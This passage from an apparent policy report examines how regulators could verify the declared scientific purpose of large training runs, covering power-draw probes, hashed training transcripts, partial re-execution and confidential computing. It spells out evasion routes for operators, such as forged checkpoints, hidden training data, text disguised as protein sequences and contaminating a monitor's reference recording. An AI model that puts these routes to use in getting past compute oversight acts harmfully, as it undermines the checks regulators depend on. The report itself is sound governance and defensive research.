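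The main obstacle is how much these counters slow a job down. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job would run 13 to 54 times as long. If the overhead were similar for training, Evo 2's training run of about 32 days would take about 14 months even at the lower figure. Checking only one training step in a thousand would add about 1% to 5%. This sampling would work only if the operator could neither predict which steps the inspector would check nor switch to a harmless model when the counters started.

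### Which fields look separable

Weather and language training look like the easiest pair to tell apart, at least when the weather model learns from detailed global grids. Their storage traffic differs widely, and their operations and outputs often differ too. A classifier that combined these signals would probably do well on undisguised jobs, though it might confuse weather models with models trained on video.

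Materials models also seem distinguishable from language models, mainly because they use message passing, 32-bit arithmetic and extra derivatives. This is less certain, since developers can train materials models in shorter number formats and have them predict forces directly. The volume of data should distinguish weather models from materials models, but few rules would depend on that difference.

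Protein and DNA models are the hardest to distinguish from language models because they can have the same architecture, number format, memory use and communication pattern, and they read similarly small amounts of data. Their small output layer is the main remaining difference. Detecting it would probably take a very fast probe or intrusive counters, and the difference would mostly disappear if the language model were byte-level.

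Hardware measurements are likely to be of limited help with both kinds of rule that distinguish training runs by subject. Under a rule that exempts narrow science, it would be most useful to recognize weather and materials runs, but most of those are too small to reach the thresholds anyway. A rule with a lower threshold for biology would require separating biological from language-model training at around 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, where both kinds of run exist and measurements are least likely to tell them apart.

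Better sensors would make architectures easier to recognize, but the same architecture can serve different purposes. A developer could train a byte-level model on DNA one week and English the next, with the same code, batch size and number of parameters. The chips would perform the same operations in the same order. The values they process would differ and might change the power draw slightly, but no published detector seems to use this effect to identify the subject of the data.

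The same problem arises within biology. If another team repeated Evo 2's training but included the viral sequences its developers left out, the run might raise much greater concern about misuse, yet its total compute, matrix sizes and memory use could be practically the same.

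## Whether a declared scientific purpose can be checked

If two training runs perform the same operations on the same chips, a verifier, such as a regulator or another government's inspectors, can distinguish them only by their data, code and finished models. The operator could declare these to the verifier. Checking a declaration is easier than inferring a run's purpose from its power draw, because the verifier has one specific account to test.

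### Saved records and partial re-execution

In Shavit's scheme, the operator keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings needed to repeat the run, the data in the order the model processed them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. Each chip occasionally stores a hash of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. An inspector collects hashes from a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript behind each one.

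The inspector picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, trains from the first checkpoint in each pair on the listed data, and compares the result with the second. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and small numerical differences would make the two runs diverge.

A verifier has to inspect far more chips to catch smaller training runs. Shavit aims for a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days. For a run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly larger than Evo 2's, that takes 29 inspections a year if the owner has 1,000 chips and about 3,000 if it has 100,000. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, the 2023 US threshold for biological models, Shavit's formula gives roughly 750 inspections a year for the smaller owner and 76,000 for the larger.

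Scientific institutes also use these chips for ordinary simulation. Shavit gives climate modeling as an example and sees no straightforward way to distinguish it from training, so some of an owner's chips would have to stay exempt for now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that simulations could also save their state at intervals, so that an inspector could check them by re-running the computation between two saved states.

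### Tying the record to the data

A dishonest operator might construct a false transcript that passes these checks. Earlier research found two ways to do it. The operator can choose a supposedly random starting point close to the model it wants to end with, or invent training examples that push the parameters in a chosen direction. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, block both by letting the data determine the starting point and the order of training. The operator hashes every example and combines the hashes into a seed,

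s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r),

where d₁ to dₙ are the examples, H is the hash function, ∘ joins codes end to end, and r is a random number that allows several runs on the same data. A public random-number generator turns s into the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one letter of one example reshuffles everything, so the operator can't prepare a special example for a known moment in the run.

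Their other test relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, memorization is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

In experiments on language models with up to 1 billion parameters, memorization of an example was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then faded. Invented checkpoints don't show this peak. Testing for it needs only forward passes, and checking 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute used for the run.

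Re-running a segment can detect undeclared examples, which the memorization test can't find because the inspector doesn't have them. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data, the re-run ended noticeably far from the reported checkpoint. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected, since the inspector might never re-run those segments.

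The developers of the memorization test tried it only on language models and expect that it may need modification for models trained many times over on less data. Weather models are an extreme case. GraphCast was trained on 9.6 million examples drawn from about 57,000 weather states, which amounts to about 170 passes through the data. After that many passes, the model may show little extra memorization of the latest examples, in which case an inspector would have to rely more on re-running segments of the training.

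The seed also requires the data to exist before training starts. This is manageable for a materials model like GNoME, whose developers retrained it in rounds and could have hashed each round's data separately. The seed doesn't work for a system that generates its own data continuously as it learns.

### Inspecting a declared weather run

Suppose a weather center declares a run like the main part of GraphCast's training, with 300,000 updates on 39 years of public weather records. An inspection could go as follows.

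1. Before training, the center hashes each weather state, derives the seed, and sends the inspector the hashes and the code.
2. The inspector downloads the same years from the European archive, about 54 terabytes, prepares them with the center's code and calculates the hashes independently. If they match, the declared data really are weather records.
3. During training, the center saves a checkpoint every 100 updates and sends the inspector its hash. This divides the run into 3,000 segments. With 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimizer's running averages, the checkpoints take up about 1.3 terabytes.
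4. After training, the inspector draws 29 segments at random, re-runs them and compares the results with the center's checkpoints.

The comparison uses a relative error. If W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W the center's checkpoint at the end and Ŵ the inspector's result, then

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. Suppose both versions moved 10 units from the start and ended 0.2 apart. The error is 2%. If honest repetitions usually differ by 1% to 3%, the inspector accepts the segment. An error of 40% would call for an explanation.

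If a share q of the segments is false, the chance that k draws include at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If a tenth are false, 29 draws give a 95% chance. Those 29 segments contain 2,900 updates, about 1% of the run. Rerunning them on 32 chips like the original ones would take six or seven hours at most.

The second step is the most likely to cause trouble. Hashes match only if the data are identical bit for bit, and a different file format or regridding program can change the last digit of a temperature. The center would have to specify its data preparation exactly, or the inspector would have to check whether the values agree within a tolerance.

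### Numerical differences

Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, often in an order that varies from run to run, and a different chip may use another order. The inspector therefore needs a tolerance and hardware similar to the center's. GraphCast's developers used Google's TPUs, and an inspector with NVIDIA chips might not reproduce their results closely enough.

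Developers can eliminate the differences. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model with checkpoints published every 100 steps, from which anyone can repeat every training step bit for bit, even on an ordinary processor. But its main matrix calculations ran several times slower than usual, which few weather centers would accept for a run lasting weeks. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as hard to achieve in optimized training and instead compares gradients within a tolerance set by experiment.

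In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a tolerance-based method for scientists who check each other's models. The scientist being checked registers hashes of the checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will re-run. Across 2,700 runs of three small neural networks, the method rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cheating and false accusations, was between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1. Re-running segments could detect fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics, which statistical checks on the gradients couldn't.

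These networks had at most 500,000 parameters. GraphCast has about 75 times that many and Evo 2 about 80,000 times, so the results are weak evidence of how much numerical noise a large scientific run would produce.

### What an inspector can see

An inspector who has the code, the data and a checkpoint has several kinds of evidence that a current probe can't provide, though each kind has a weakness.

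| Evidence | Weather model | Language model | How an operator might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition of the data | Gridded records that match a public archive | Text and code | Train on undeclared data as well |
| Inputs and outputs | Wind, temperature and pressure at fixed points | Tokens, and a probability for each possible next token | Encode text as values on a grid |
| Loss function | Usually the error in the forecast values | Penalty for giving the right token a low probability | Bury a second loss in complicated code |
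| Checkpoint's results on language tasks | Can't attempt them | Well above chance | Train the model to fail unless it receives a secret phrase |

An operator who used several of these tricks at once would have to make them consistent with each other and with the re-run segments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests requiring a standard structure for the training program, with separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the update. The inspector could then replace the operator's gradient calculation with a trusted one. This would make it harder to write code that appears to train a model but actually copies in parameters prepared elsewhere and hidden in the data.

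Output type is weaker evidence for a protein model, because a developer could encode English text as amino acids. Two amino acids have 400 possible combinations, enough to represent all 256 bytes. An inspector with access to the training loss could probably still catch a disguised language model fairly easily. A good language model needs roughly one bit to predict each byte of English, or half a bit per amino acid in this code, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.4. The large protein models discussed earlier have perplexities around 11. To raise the average to that level with random letters, the developer would have to make about three quarters of the tokens noise, which would roughly quadruple the compute. This calculation uses typical figures, and nobody seems to have tested it.

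### A protein run on confidential sequences

Suppose a company trains a protein model on sequences it collected itself. It can still register hashes and save checkpoints, but the inspector has no public archive to compare them with. The hash of an unseen file shows only that the file hasn't changed. *AIBoMGen* (2026) has the same limit. In this working prototype, a platform runs the training job for the developer and signs hashes of the dataset and the finished model. The signed hashes are good evidence of which dataset the developer used, but they don't show what kind of sequences it contains.

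The company could hand over its data, as the MIRI draft would require, but its sequences may be its main asset. Choi and colleagues' method also assumes a verifier who can see everything and keep it secret. Shavit instead proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The inspector's tests would run on the company's data inside the cluster, and only the results would leave.

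Confidential computing aims to do this with security features in the chip. As O'Gara and colleagues explain, a protected part of the hardware can run the inspector's test without exposing the data. Ideally, it also records which control software the chip has loaded. A security module signs these measurements with a private key, and the verifier uses the matching public key to confirm that they came from that chip. A company could then show that it used or avoided a particular dataset without revealing the rest of its data. The method can also protect the inspector's secrets, which matters in biology because a list of the most dangerous sequences is hazardous.

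In a pilot project with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing for safety tests of a model. Such tests are simpler than verifying a long training run on many chips, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem, partly because only some of the chips may handle the raw data. The security of confidential computing is also doubtful. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of it and related features in 2024.

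Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to the further training of language models. The verifier can check the selection of public data directly, but for private data can check only a proof that the developer kept to agreed quotas. A similar proof for a biological model might show that no more than a set share of its training sequences came from viruses. According to *OVIG*, current proof systems still require too much computation for routine use in training large models.

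Even with full access, an inspector would struggle to detect the biological case that matters most, a small amount of dangerous data hidden in a large training run. If a team repeated Evo 2's training but secretly added 100,000 viral genomes of 30,000 letters each, the addition would be 3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the run's 9.3 trillion. If the run were divided into 3,000 segments and the team spread the genomes over 1% of them, an inspector who re-ran 29 segments would have about a 25% chance of including an affected one. Even then, the re-run might not reveal the genomes, because they would make up only about 3% of that segment's data. Partial re-execution works best against large misstatements, such as a language model declared as a weather model.

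### Accounting for the other chips

An operator could train a genuine weather model on a tenth of its chips, pass every inspection, and train a language model on the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates two tasks: checking that declared work is accurate and permitted, and checking that nothing large is missing from the declarations. It describes six layers of verification that could each do both:

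- security features on the chips
- taps on the network between them
- analog sensors, combined with partial re-execution
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If one layer failed, the others could still expose a violation.

Using sensors, a verifier can compare the chip-hours that a cluster was active with the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken:

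chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization).

For example, 1,024 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilization perform about 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations. If their owner declares only a run the size of FourCastNet 3, which took 1.2 × 10²³ operations, the declared run accounts for 11% of the chip-hours.

This calculation could be unfair to honest scientists because it assumes efficient code. xTrimoPGLM-100B's training run had about 18% utilization. If a verifier assumed 40% for a run like that, the declared work would account for less than half of the chip-hours, and the verifier might suspect hidden training. Verifiers would need realistic utilization figures for unusual scientific models, or would need to help laboratories make their code faster.

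The six layers are also meant for projects that run thousands of chips for months. Evo 2's training run comes close to that scale, but GraphCast's, which used 32 chips, is far below it. The layers that rely on personnel may also be weaker in science, because a small research team has fewer potential whistleblowers than a company with hundreds of people working on one model.

### Checking declared work from the power cable

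Inspectors can't always be present, so a sensor might have to monitor the chips between visits. In November 2026, Kimpson tested a current probe for this use, recording one H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared work was idling and inference with a 168-million-parameter language model. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of this work and used it to flag any five-second window that looked different. The detectors discussed earlier instead learn from labeled examples of training.

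The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of undeclared training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. The method raised no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

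The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only declared work. One part of the recording is used to fit the model of declared work, and the other to set the threshold for flagging a window. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used for the threshold completely hid the best-disguised training and caused no extra alarms. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they knew about.

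A scientific institute's declared work would itself be training. Kimpson didn't test this case, but one result is suggestive. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the detection model's training windows, the model no longer flagged any windows from a separate full fine-tuning run. It still flagged every window from low-rank adaptation, a kind of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. A model taught to treat one kind of training as normal may therefore miss similar runs but still detect different ones.

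If that holds more widely, a monitor fitted to a weather model's training might detect a switch to a language model, because the operations usually differ. A monitor would probably not detect a switch from a DNA model to a byte-level language model with the same architecture. Scientific runs also change during training, as when Evo 2's developers moved to longer sequences, so inspectors might need a new reference at each stage. They could record it while re-running a verified segment on the operator's chips, which would also make it harder to slip other work into the reference.

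### The burden on laboratories

For most scientific runs, money would not be the main obstacle. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and re-running 1% of Evo 2's training would cost about $16,000 at the rental price used earlier. Storing 3,000 checkpoints of about 480 gigabytes each, or 1.4 petabytes in total, would be harder. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the scientist commits to a batch of checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has chosen and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. But their verifier also trains a complete reference model, so verification costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as the original training. For Evo 2 that would be $2.4 million to $3.7 million, which is hard to justify when re-running segments provides most of the evidence.

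How intrusive a check is varies much more between fields. A weather center that trains on a public archive and publishes its code gives up little by declaring its run. A biotechnology company would have to trust security features that researchers keep breaking, or give inspectors some access to its most valuable data. Many biology projects fall between these two cases. Where developers share their training data, as they do for nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's database, an inspector could check the run much as they would a weather run.

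Regulators could also start with evidence that is easier to gather. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND recommendation to combine technical detection with methods such as know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud provider identifies who is renting its chips. If a national weather service declares a run of plausible size on public data, a short review of its code and one checkpoint may be enough. An inspector could reserve the re-runs for developers who refuse that review, or whose chips have been busy much longer than the declared model should need.
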